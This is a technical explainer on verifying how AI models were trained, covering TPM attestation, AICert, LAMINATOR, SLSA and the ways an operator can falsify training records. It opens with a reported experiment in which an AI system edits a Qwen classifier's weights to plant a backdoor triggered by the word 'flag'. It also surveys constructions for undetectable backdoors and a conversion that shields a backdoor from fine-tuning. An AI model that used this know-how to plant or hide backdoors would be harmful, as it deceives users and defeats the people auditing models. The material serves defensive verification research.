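The Qwen model sorted news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make it choose "Sports" whenever an article on another subject ended with the word "flag". GPT-6 Astra edited three versions of the model. One had been fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and trains a small set of added weights.

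| Version edited | Weights changed | Accuracy before and after | Marked articles labelled "Sports", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 352,228 (0.07%) | 72.70%, 73.40% | 1.64%, 100% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79%, 94.50% | 0.94%, 100% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 564,740 (0.11%) | 95.35%, 95.16% | 0.58%, 100% |

Using poisoned data to put the same backdoor into the fully fine-tuned version changed 99.84% of the weights and lowered accuracy slightly more, to 94.02%. The experiment assumes write access to the weights before distribution, which an operator has in Run C. The method also avoids much of the preparation that Costales and colleagues needed in 2020, when they had to retrain selected weights on suitable data. But the Qwen model is tiny by current standards and had only four possible answers. Giving a large assistant a complicated hidden behaviour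 this way would probably be much harder.

### Why inspecting the weights may not help

A verifier who suspects an edit could examine the model for signs of a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical examination can succeed. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. What they proved depends on how much the examiner can see:

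| What the examiner sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only outputs, for inputs of the examiner's choice | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

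A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. The result for any classifier uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, controls the output. Only someone with the secret key can make such an input, so ordinary testing would never find one. The construction does not hide the added part from someone who reads the weights.

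The cosine result is the more serious one for weight inspection. These networks choose their first layer at random and train only the output layer. Each hidden unit calculates:

```
cos(2π(g·x + b))
```

Here x is the input, and g and b are the unit's random numbers. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit's output changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer. Finding the pattern in the weights would require solving lattice problems that also underlie the newest encryption standards.

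The attacker can run the declared training algorithm on the declared data and tamper only with the random numbers. In a training job, this would amount to editing the checkpoint for step zero. A verifier could object to initial weights that didn't match a declared seed, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers itself.

These theorems don't directly cover modern language models, whose first layers are trained along with the rest. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out that the cosine backdoor is weak, because an attacker without the key can efficiently do better. Their own construction works for deep networks and resists even a detector with unlimited computing power. Adding its secret vector to any input gives a different input with nearly the same output, which could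 produce a false match in a recognition system. The construction requires a first layer that stays random and turns n input values into a much smaller number, m. A detector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to ordinary practice by editing the final layers of pre-trained image classifiers. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. They also tried three published detectors and measured each one's advantage:

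```
advantage = |2 × P(correct) − 1|
```

The average was 0.12, which corresponds to being right 56% of the time when half the models have backdoors. Suppose a detector flags 20% of clean models and 32% of backdoored ones. A verifier who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor should lower that estimate only to about 8.6% after the model passes.

Their proof assumes that the sparse PCA problem is hard, and it compares the edited model with the original plus random noise. The researchers argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy version because that version gives the same answers as the original. A cautious verifier doesn't have to accept it, and could ask why a supposedly untouched model contains noise. The verifier might also notice an accuracy loss of eight points.

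The theory is less settled for language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues built backdoors that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, but did not fully hide their presence. Other researchers have extended undetectability to some language models using program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

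A verifier can find some backdoors by inspecting the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that removed the backdoor from 14 of 17 fine-tuned models, without much damage to their other abilities, when it had a clean model for comparison. With only the original base model, it succeeded on 11. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the weights are clean.

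None of these proofs affects a comparison of digests. Even the most carefully hidden backdoor would have changed the file's digest, so if somebody had recorded 6b2e in Run C, a comparison would have shown that the file had changed.

### Resuming from an edited checkpoint

Suppose a server fails on day 30 and the operator edits the latest checkpoint before restarting the job. The restart would look normal, and the program, data and settings would be exactly as declared for the remaining 12 days. A claim that they were as declared during those 12 days would be true, even though the finished model partly depends on the edit.

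The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes an edit. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors in some configurations but not reliably. In the experiments with 17 models, the trigger still worked 99% of the time after further fine-tuning on the defender's data. Souly and colleagues found that clean examples removed most of a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. An edit made late in training is more likely to last, because few steps remain and developers often lower the learning rate for those steps.

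Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent. The converted network is a constant factor larger and has one extra layer. The conversion could protect a backdoor in a finished model from a customer's fine-tuning. It would be a poor way to tamper with a training run, because the architecture would no longer match the declared one and the resumed job would learn nothing.

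To detect an edit made before a restart, a verifier needs to compare the digest of the checkpoint the program saved with the digest of the one it loaded. Linking every restart to the previous save in this way would also help a verifier recompute part of the run. OpenSSF quotes Maruseac's advice to sign a model at training time and verify it at every use, and resuming a job is a use. But signing every checkpoint achieves little if nobody checks the signature when the job loads one, and on an ordinary server the operator controls the program that would check it.

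### Hashing weights before they leave memory

The training program could hash the weights in memory before writing them to storage. In Run C, it would have calculated the hash 6b2e at about 14:00, and the checkpoint edited later would not have matched it.

Hashing a checkpoint takes a manageable amount of time. For a model with seven billion weights, the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages take up 84 GB, which one processor core hashing 1 GB per second could process in 84 seconds. If 512 workers each held an equal share, they could hash their shares in parallel in about 0.16 seconds, then combine the digests in a manifest.

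The checkpoint's digest may not match the released file even if everyone is honest. Developers often round the 32-bit weights to 16 bits for release, which changes the digest. An auditor with access to the training checkpoint can repeat the rounding and compare the result with the release, but a customer who has only the released file has to rely on a signed record of the conversion.

The harder problem is deciding whose code should do the hashing:

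| Code that calculates the first digest | Edits that a later comparison can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signing software run at release | Those made after signing | Anyone with root can edit the file first |
| Storage system, when the file arrives | Those made after arrival | The file may change before it arrives |
| Training program, before writing the file | Those made after hashing | Root can alter the program or its memory |
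| Training program in protected memory | Those made after hashing | The verifier has to trust the processor and know what the program does |

Sigstore's proposal belongs mostly in the third row. When a developer saves a model with the usual function, the machine learning library would sign it automatically. This leaves much less time to edit the model before it is signed than signing at release does, and it's a sensible precaution against outsiders and mistakes. But the library runs inside the training process, where root can replace the saving function or change the weights just before it runs. Extending a PCR with the digest wouldn't solve this, because the TPM accepts whatever digest a program sends.

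*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) takes the approach in the last row. It treats the prover's operating system and hypervisor as untrusted and runs the training in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects from both. The enclave signs a statement that links the model to its dataset, architecture and training settings. The verifier can identify which code was loaded from a hash of the enclave's initial memory.

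The protected code has to do the training as well as the hashing. An enclave that only hashed files the operator gave it would sign d904 just as it would sign 6b2e.

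## Can an administrator get the TPM to sign a false training record?

Yes, an administrator can do this without forging a signature or breaking the TPM. In some proposals for proving provenance, a program on the training server extends a PCR with digests of the dataset and the finished weights, and the TPM signs the result. But the TPM accepts digests from any program, as Keylime warns, so an administrator can submit false ones and the log will still match the register. The TPM reserves a few registers for a special launch procedure, but PCRs 0 to 15 have no such protection.

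The Keylime project considers this acceptable for the usual purpose of an IMA log, which is to reveal unauthorised changes to files. False entries do little harm there, because the verifier checks for bad entries and an intruder can't remove the true entry for a file that IMA has already measured. A provenance claim instead relies on the presence of a good entry, such as the digest of the declared dataset, and anyone with access to the TPM can add one.

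### A valid quote for the wrong dataset

Suppose a developer has published 3f8a as the digest of dataset D but trains its model on a different dataset, D′. One register holds the training record and starts at zero. The values are again invented.

| Step | What happens | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program sends the TPM the digest of D, 3f8a | H(0000 \|\| 3f8a) = b7e1 |
| 2 | The training program trains the model on D′ | b7e1 |
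| 3 | A program hashes the finished weights and sends the digest, 52cd | H(b7e1 \|\| 52cd) = 0c94 |
| 4 | The verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it with the register's value | 0c94 |
| 5 | The verifier replays the log and compares both digests with the published dataset and model | 0c94 |

Every check passes. The signature is valid, replaying the log gives 0c94, 3f8a matches D, and 52cd matches the released model. Training on D would have produced different weights, but the verifier can't predict their digest without repeating the run.

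The TPM did receive 3f8a and then 52cd, so the record it signed is accurate. The verifier infers from these two entries that the weights came from D, and that inference is false. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, describes a quote as in effect a signature over the event log. The signature shows what programs reported and in what order, but not whether the reports were true. The server may never have held a copy of D, since a program can send D's published digest without it.

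Once 3f8a is recorded, the register does prevent anyone, including the developer, from replacing it with the digest of a third dataset. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends a similar protection, in which developers commit dataset hashes to an append-only public log before training starts. Only the declaration would become immutable, though the paper says data lineage would be "immutable from inception". A developer could log the digest of D months before training on D′.

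A program can also get a record signed without extending a register. A quote includes a short piece of data from whoever requests it, which is usually the verifier's nonce. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using this field for records of inference, the use of a trained model to answer queries. Software on the device assembles a record containing the time, the hashes of the query and response, and the model's digest, and the TPM signs it together with the PCR values. The verifier then makes five checks:

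1. The TPM's certificate comes from its manufacturer.
2. The signature on the quote is valid.
3. The PCR values match an approved system image.
4. The model's digest matches the one its vendor published.
5. The response matches its hash in the record.

Dishonest software could copy the vendor's published digest into the record even if a different model had produced the response. Every check except the third would still pass, and the third would fail only if the software had changed the boot measurements. Software that an operator starts after boot does not change them.

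*Aegon* (2026) proposes a system for recording how AI companies access publishers' content. Its mobile receipts are signed with a key that the phone's hardware protects. According to its list of limitations, attestation proves that the key is in the hardware but not that the app using it is intact, and the system can't guarantee a complete record if the platform is adversarial.

### How AICert records a fine-tuning run

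AICert is a prototype that uses a TPM to sign a record of fine-tuning. Mithril Security, the French start-up behind PoisonGPT, developed it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Aguirre and Millet (2024) presented the project in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* and said that TPMs create certificates offering "irrefutable proof of model provenance".

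The developer, whom Mithril calls the AI builder, rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from an image that contains AICert's server program. The builder's software checks a quote from the machine and sends a configuration file that specifies exact versions of a base model and a dataset. The server downloads and hashes both, then runs the fine-tuning with Axolotl, an open-source training tool, in a container that has no connection to the outside. It then hashes the new weights, obtains a quote and returns the certificate.

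Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describe the registers slightly differently. The overview says that PCRs 0 to 13 receive their values at boot, but later says the server records the outputs in PCR 8. The attestation page also puts the inputs in PCR 14 and the outputs in PCR 8, but elsewhere calls these the "last two PCRs". Both pages agree on the specific register numbers, so the looser descriptions are probably mistakes. The README file in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's code repository, supplies the details of the boot registers:

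| PCR | Contents | When recorded | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware measurements | Boot | File generated with the image |
| 4 | Kernel, initial RAM disk and boot stub, combined in one file | Boot | File generated with the image |
| 12, 13 | Kernel command line and system extensions, which should both be absent | Boot | Zero |
| 15 | Digest of the server's certificate | Before training | User checks by hand |
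| 14 | Digests of the base model, dataset and other inputs | Before training | User checks by hand |
| 8 | Digests of the outputs, including the new weights | After training | User checks by hand |

PCR 8 normally holds GRUB's commands, but AICert's sample file of boot measurements has no value for it, so the register is probably empty until training ends. The certificate in PCR 15 protects the connection to the server. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* describes an earlier product with the same arrangement, in which the server creates the certificate inside the protected machine and includes its hash in the quote. A client can then tell that its encrypted connection ends at the machine that produced the quote.

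For the manual checks, Mithril tells users to compare SHA-256 digests for code from GitHub and SHA-1 digests for other input files. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An attacker has to prepare both files together, so this weakness matters most when the person choosing the dataset is the suspect, as the builder is here.

Azure supplies AICert's virtual TPM and, according to Mithril Security, verifies the key that signs the quote. AICert's trust model lists the cloud provider as trusted. That's reasonable when a small company rents a machine from Microsoft, which has little reason to help the company lie. But if a developer ran AICert in its own data centre, it would supply the TPM and verify the key used to support its own claim.

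### The compute figure

The certificate also records how much computation the run used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that AI governance frameworks increasingly use total training compute to identify high-impact models, but that enforcement relies on self-reporting.

AICert's figure comes from the trainer in Transformers, Hugging Face's machine learning library. By default, this library makes a rough estimate:

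```
C ≈ 6NT
```

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights, and T is the number of tokens. The README's sample model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion weights, so training it on one million tokens would take about 6.6 × 10^15 operations.

Mithril prefers this figure to multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time, which gives only an upper limit. An NVIDIA A100, the GPU in AICert's default virtual machine, can perform about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run took two minutes, the limit would be about 3.7 × 10^16, more than five times the library's estimate.

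The library's number is more accurate than the upper limit if nobody has altered the training program, but an altered program could report any number. The upper limit doesn't depend on the program, provided the verifier gets the number of GPUs and the running time from another source, such as the cloud provider's billing records. The upper limit may therefore be better evidence for a verifier who distrusts the builder.

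### When the proof would hold

In the example of D and D′, the TPM may be unable to identify which program sent a digest, but a verifier can work it out if only one program could have sent it.

Suppose the measured image is fixed and public and has no administrator login. The verifier has read the server program's source code and knows that the program hashes each dataset it downloads and then trains on that same copy. If nobody can run anything else that reaches the TPM, only the server program could have written the entry in PCR 14. Keylime describes this kind of reasoning, in which trust in one log can depend on first verifying another. For example, the boot log identifies the kernel that produces the IMA log. The same argument would cover Run C, in which the operator edited the final checkpoint before anyone hashed it, because AICert's server hashes the weights itself.

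LAMINATOR (Duddu et al.) avoids some of this reasoning. The processor attests to the enclave code that signs the training record, so the verifier doesn't have to rule out every other program on the machine.

AICert's proof therefore holds only if the verifier has trustworthy reference values for the image, nobody can run other code on the machine after it boots, the cloud provider is honest, and AICert's own software has no serious flaws. Mithril acknowledges the last two conditions, saying that people need to inspect AICert from the operating system to the server program and that it is "not a silver bullet". Because the proof is conditional, "irrefutable" is too strong. Aguirre and Millet also say that the measured values will change if someone tries to modify the machine's state, but this is true only for the parts of the state that are measured.

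Even if all four conditions hold, the certificate proves less than some of the project's descriptions suggest. The overview says that AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data. Yet Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says builders can use AICert to prove that a model was not trained on copyrighted data, and Aguirre and Millet say a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. A digest identifies a dataset, but someone still has to examine the dataset for copyrighted text or poisoned examples. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning. The base model's digest identifies the model the builder started with, but not the data that model was trained on.

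### Does AICert's image meet the conditions?

The documentation describes some of the necessary restrictions. The host's firewall drops incoming traffic except for local connections, DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses) and replies to requests from the machine. This should block ordinary remote logins. According to Mithril Security, the firewall rules are part of the measured image, so changing them would change PCR 4 and the client would refuse to connect.

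For that to work, the file measured into PCR 4 must contain the rest of the system's files or a digest that covers them. Mithril builds the image with mkosi. Edgeless Systems, which also uses mkosi, says the tool can protect the main file system with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks data against known hashes as the kernel reads it. The README does not say whether AICert uses this option.

The README also does not mention administrator logins. A firewall would not necessarily stop someone using the cloud platform's own management tools, such as a console or an agent that runs commands for the customer. The builder controls the Azure account, so a verifier would need to confirm from the image's source code that these routes are closed. It is plausible that administrators cannot log in, but the documentation alone does not prove it.

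The reference values are a clearer problem. The attestation page describes the base image as fixed and open to public audit, but the README tells users to build the image themselves, and the build script also generates the reference measurements. A verifier who accepts those measurements from the builder is checking the builder's image against the builder's own values. The builder could change the server program to record D while training on D′, and the altered image would match the measurements generated with it. To rule this out, the verifier would have to build the image independently from reviewed source code and get the same measurements. The overview lists reproducibility as a purpose of the image but doesn't report testing it.

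Aguirre and Millet list several limitations of AICert. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested its robustness. It worked only on Azure, only with data publicly available online, and only for fine-tuning, though Millet said in *AICert v1.0* that the team aimed to extend it to the full training process. On its project page, Mithril listed support for multiple GPUs as "coming soon" and warned against using AICert in production.

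The project appears to have stopped there. The last recorded change to the code was on 25 June 2024, four weeks before FLI published its account, according to a May 2025 copy of the repository's record. Aguirre and Millet had said the next step would be to support Azure's confidential GPUs, but nobody had added this to the repository by May 2025. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the French AI company H Company had acquired Mithril in a deal that closed in the second half of 2024.

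## Which claims about training rest entirely on the prover's word?

A claim about training rests on the prover's word if a dishonest operator could supply the same evidence for a false claim. Even an honest developer is asking to be taken at its word when it offers a boot quote as proof of its dataset, or an AICert certificate for an image whose reference values also come from the builder.

A likelihood ratio expresses this more exactly:

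```
LR = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)
```

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". To update on the evidence, a verifier multiplies its previous odds for the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the verifier is relying on what it already thought of the prover.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer used only the declared dataset. The developer then produces a valid quote whose event log lists the expected firmware and kernel. An honest developer would do this 95% of the time and fail the other 5% because of unannounced firmware updates. A developer that used other data runs the same kind of servers with the same updates, so it would succeed and fail at the same rates. The verifier's estimate therefore stays at 80%, whether the quote matches or not.

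Suppose the verifier also gives an 80% chance to the claim that the server started with the declared kernel. If that claim were false, the quote would match perhaps 1% of the time, because of faulty firmware or a mistake in the reference values. The ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95, so a matching quote raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 380 to 1, and the estimate from 80% to 99.7%. The same quote doesn't change the verifier's estimate for the claim about the data.

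In practice the ratio may be slightly above 1, because some dishonest operators are careless. If one in ten developers that used other data had also changed the kernel and failed the check, the ratio for the data claim would be about 1.11, and a valid quote would raise the estimate from 80% to 82%. A verifier shouldn't rely on such mistakes, since an operator who knows what the verifier will check can prepare for it. Asking for more documents doesn't help if the operator controls them all, because a signed manifest, a training log and a loss curve that each have a ratio of 1 also have a combined ratio of 1.

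### Eleven claims about a training run

In the table, "protected code" means a program that the verifier has reviewed and that the operator cannot alter while it runs.

| Claim | What a valid boot quote supports | Action that defeats the claim | Assumption that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These machines trained the model | Genuine TPMs signed the quotes | Training on other servers | Independent records link each TPM to a server and the job to those servers |
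| The servers started with this firmware and kernel | The claim itself, given sound reference values | Using firmware that hashes one file and runs another | The earliest firmware is honest, and the reference values don't come from the prover |
| This training code ran | Only the kernel it started on | Injecting code or swapping a library | Trustworthy software measures the code as it loads, and nobody can alter it afterwards |
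| The run used these hyperparameters | Nothing | Overriding a setting at launch or in memory | Protected code takes its settings only from a hashed file |
| The run used this data | Nothing | Substituting records after hashing | Protected code hashes each record and trains on that same copy |
| The data came in this order | Nothing | Altering the sampler | Protected code uses a declared seed and sampling method |
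| The run used no other data | Nothing | Adding data by any unrecorded route | The evidence covers every route into the weights |
| The run used this much compute | Nothing | Reporting a false count or leaving out servers | Someone independent counts the chips and hours |
| This checkpoint came from this run | Nothing | Swapping checkpoints at a save or restart | Protected code hashes the weights at every save and checks them at every load |
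| Nobody edited the model after training | Nothing | Editing the weights before signing | Protected code hashes the final weights before anyone can reach them |
| The model achieved these test results | Nothing | Testing another model or reporting a false score | The verifier runs the test, or protected code runs it on a suitable test set |

The quote strongly supports only the claim about firmware and kernel. It partly supports the claim about machines. For instance, a developer could present genuine quotes from 64 servers that sat idle while 80 others trained the model. The quotes would show that the 64 TPMs exist and what their servers booted, but the verifier would have only the developer's word that those servers did the training.

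Many of the other claims depend on the training code, because the digest of a configuration file or dataset means little unless the code used it. A verifier should therefore establish which code ran before spending much effort on the digests. Compute and test results are partial exceptions, because someone outside the training process can measure them.

In LAMINATOR, Duddu and colleagues have an enclave run the model on a test set and sign the accuracy together with the digests of the model and the test set. This prevents the prover from inventing a score or testing a different model. But the prover supplies the test set, so the researchers suggest that an outside certifier vouch for its quality. Even a certified test set can give a misleading score if the prover also trained on it. The score would be correct, but how well it measures ability would depend on the prover's claim that the run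 used no data beyond what was declared.

An enclave also can't determine where a dataset came from or whether its owner consented to its use. Duddu and colleagues leave such facts to outside certifiers. They note that attestation can confirm that a program used differential privacy, a method for limiting what a model reveals about individual records, but not that the programmer implemented it correctly.

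### Where boot measurements help

How useful a quote is also depends on who might have made the claim false. Someone who tampers with a server's firmware before delivery doesn't control the manufacturer's reference values, so a proper check is likely to expose the change. The quote is therefore useful evidence against this kind of tampering, though it would be worthless against an operator with root.

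Quotes are also useful for catching mistakes. Suppose each of 64 servers has an independent 2% chance of missing a kernel update. The chance that at least one starts with the old kernel is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. An honest developer could easily make a false statement about its cluster unknowingly, and a quote from each server would show which ones need fixing.

Measured boot can also expose an employee without root who restarts a server from their own drive to bypass its access controls. A correct quote gives some assurance that the server started with the kernel meant to keep different users' processes separate. However, employees usually don't need root to change their own training jobs, and the quote doesn't reveal those changes.

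Software developers face a similar problem when they publish a program and want users to know how they built it. SLSA's *Build* track, part of a specification whose name stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines three levels of evidence above having none:

| Level | What it requires | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of who built the software, how, and from what main inputs | Very little |
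| Build L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build L3 | A hardened service whose users cannot reach the signing key or interfere with other builds | Exploiting a flaw that most attackers could not |

Even the lowest SLSA level can reveal that someone built a release from the wrong version of the source code. According to SLSA, the second level deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. A boot quote may deter an employee in the same way, since getting around it takes a deliberate act. This is less reassuring if the company has decided to misreport its training, because the employee is then following instructions.

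A TPM meets part of the requirement for Build L3, because root cannot copy out its signing key. But root can still send the TPM false digests, so a training record can be easy to falsify even if its signing key is well protected.

### Why "no other data" is the hardest claim

A prover needs evidence of only one event to support the claim that a run used dataset D. If the prover also claims that the run used nothing else, they need evidence about every way other data could have reached the weights. Undeclared data could enter through a second input file, an altered batch in memory, an unlisted server, or a base model already trained on it. The evidence has to cover the whole period from the first weights to the release.

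Suppose a monitoring system would record undeclared data with probability q, and never raises a false alarm. If it records none, the likelihood ratio for the claim "no other data" is:

```
LR = 1 / (1 − q)
```

The ratio is 2 when q = 0.5 and 100 when q = 0.99. If the system records nothing useful, q is 0 and the ratio is 1.

An average value of q can be badly misleading. Suppose there are ten routes into the weights and the system monitors nine of them perfectly. If a mistake is equally likely on any route, q is 0.9 and the ratio is 10, which makes the evidence fairly good against mistakes. But an operator who knows about the gap will use the unmonitored route, so q is zero and the evidence is worthless against that operator.

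The multiset hash in PAL\*M covers only the records that pass through the program's data reader. To rule out data reaching the model by other routes, the verifier has to review the rest of the program and the history of the starting weights.

SLSA's record format has the same problem with software. It lists the files a build needed, but *package v1*, the documentation for a code library that implements the format, describes the list's completeness as "best effort" through at least Build L3. For example, a build script may download a second script, which then downloads another file. The list should include both downloads, but a file's absence from it doesn't prove that the build didn't use that file.

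The rule is stricter for settings that come from the build service's customer. A release candidate for version 1 of the SLSA specification requires the list of these settings to be complete at Build L3, so an outside party must have no other way to influence the build. The service can enforce this by refusing any other input. But the rule does not constrain the service itself. *package v1* says the settings that the service controls do not need to be verified, because the build system is "already trusted". A developer that trains a model on its own cluster is both the customer and the service, so the undeclared data could be among the settings that nobody checks.

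"Nobody edited the model after training" is also a negative claim, but it is easier to support because the verifier can compare the released model with a trustworthy digest from the end of training. The verifier has no similarly simple check for undeclared data.

### Whom the published frameworks trust

Projects that record how developers train models differ mainly in whom the verifier must trust. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service that produces a signed "AI bill of materials", a list of a training job's data, settings, software and outputs. Unlike Atlas and LAMINATOR, the service doesn't use protected hardware.

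| System | Who may be dishonest | Who or what must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Compute providers, model-sharing sites, and producers of models and datasets | Processor hardware, cryptography, verifiers, model users, and the service that keeps the public log |
| AIBoMGen | The customer who submits the training job | The training service, its administrators and its signing key |
| LAMINATOR | The prover, including its operating system and hypervisor | The enclave, its manufacturer and outside certifiers |

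Atlas has the broadest list of possible adversaries. Spoczynski and colleagues consider producers who leave out or misdescribe a model's components, perhaps to avoid regulation, and who collude with a compute provider. Software on the provider's machines hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of production and sends signed records to a transparency service, which also keeps the reference values that verifiers use.

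Atlas is only as independent as its transparency service. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services. A vendor that ran one for its own model would be both a possible adversary and a trusted party. As with AICert, the verifier would then need to get the reference values from someone else.

The researchers also exclude physical attacks and attacks that extract secrets from enclaves through side effects such as timing. This omission is more serious when the developer owns the data centre than when it rents machines, because an owner has the hardware in its possession. They acknowledge that GPU attestation remains difficult to integrate. Their tests fine-tuned the BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, but the researchers argue for its security from its design and report no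 test against a dishonest producer.

AIBoMGen takes the simpler approach of running a fixed training procedure that customers cannot change. They upload a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface, and the service hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the training record. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that letting customers run their own code on the training machines would fundamentally undermine the system's guarantees, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) with TensorFlow.

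The record takes very little time to produce. On a machine with a single consumer GPU, a job of 100 passes through the data took about 231 seconds, and the bill of materials took 0.38 seconds. The researchers also report that the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to its files. But it would not detect poisoned data in a valid format, and an intruder who escaped the training container or stole the signing key could falsify the record.

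Whoever has root on the service's machines could do the same, so a customer's claims now depend on the service's word. That can be an improvement. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, and an agency would normally have little reason to help a developer lie. But if a large developer ran AIBoMGen in its own data centre, the "neutral observer" would be the prover. The researchers also suggest adding digests of the service's own code to the record, but this would not solve the problem, because the same service would report those digests.

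The service currently holds the only signing key, but they suggest that in a production version each approved organisation could control its own. This could weaken the record because, unless the service also signed it, a developer could use its own key to sign a bill of materials for a job the service never ran.

With LAMINATOR, the verifier has to trust the fewest people in the prover's organisation. The verifier keeps a list of approved enclave programs and the claims that each may certify, so a program approved to measure accuracy cannot certify a training run. Someone still has to review each program and decide what its signature should mean. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote this list into the verifier's software.

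In LAMINATOR, measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to the time of a training run already inside an enclave, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself. The models were also tiny. One text classifier with about two million weights took 59 hours to train on a CPU. These results therefore don't show that a large training run could move into an enclave with little slowdown.

Some frameworks have no independent observer. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed records that link a model's weights to its training data and code. It rightly criticises model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, for being self-reported. It claims too much, however, in saying that its own links ensure "verifiable dataset usage", although it does caution that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". Signing protects the records from later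 changes by other people, but it doesn't stop a developer from signing a false link.

### How SLSA and RATS describe the same dependence

SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, covers the machines that run a build service. At its second level, a virtual TPM provides evidence that the build machine started from the expected image. This level treats the provider of the underlying computers as "fully trusted". It also assumes full trust in software included in the image or installed later, and the draft warns that malicious software with privileged access might bypass the protections. An operator with root on a training server has that kind of access.

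The third level adds confidential VMs, which reduce the trust the verifier must place in the provider. The draft is inconsistent about what this achieves. In one passage, the third level provides evidence of "continuous integrity" for the machine's whole lifetime, but the formal summary refers only to the machine's initial state. The draft also describes a possible fourth level that would check integrity during the build. It is therefore safer to treat the third level as protection against the host, not as proof that nobody inside the machine changed the build.

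Applying the draft to a large training run would also require new rules. It currently covers only hosted build services, not software running directly on a company's own hardware, and its section on builds spread across several machines contains only a to-do note.

RATS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, separates the jobs that people and machines perform when they produce and check evidence. Applied to a training run, the main roles might look like this:

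| RATS role | Task | Who might perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The training server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The kernel's vendor, or the developer |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | An auditor, or a service run by the developer |
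| Verifier owner | Sets that policy | The auditor, or the developer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer or regulator |

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to perform several of these roles, which is often sensible when a company checks its own laptops. In a training audit, though, the developer might supply the reference values, set the policy and run the checking service. A customer who received only the result would then have a signed statement that the developer had approved its own server. Readers can find such overlaps by writing a name beside each role in the table.

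RATS also distinguishes between the environment that collects evidence and the target environment that the evidence describes. Birkholz and colleagues require that the target be unable to give the collector false information about itself or tamper with the collector. The chain of measurements can extend beyond boot, with the kernel collecting evidence about an application. For a training job, the kernel would be the collector and the training process the target. They would be separated as required only if something prevented an operator with root from altering the kernel. Birkholz and colleagues list restricting root access as one of the measures for a "minimally protected" system, and suggest stronger isolation, such as an enclave, for a moderately protected one.

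## Does removing administrator access or using confidential hardware close the gap?

Neither closes the gap alone. Removing administrator logins from a server keeps the developer from changing a training job from inside the machine, but whoever controls the host can still tamper with the job from outside. Confidential hardware prevents that, but anyone with root inside the protected machine can still change the job. Together they block most of the changes an operator could otherwise make, provided that the verifier has reviewed the software and nobody physically attacks the hardware.

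### Building an image with no administrator

A machine image contains everything on a server's system disk, including the kernel, the libraries and the training program. A developer can build one that starts the training automatically and leaves out every way of logging in, such as remote shells and cloud management agents. Some programs in the image will still run as root, and an intruder might take one over. The developer therefore also has to restrict what root can do, and each of the usual settings blocks only some of the ways root could change the training.

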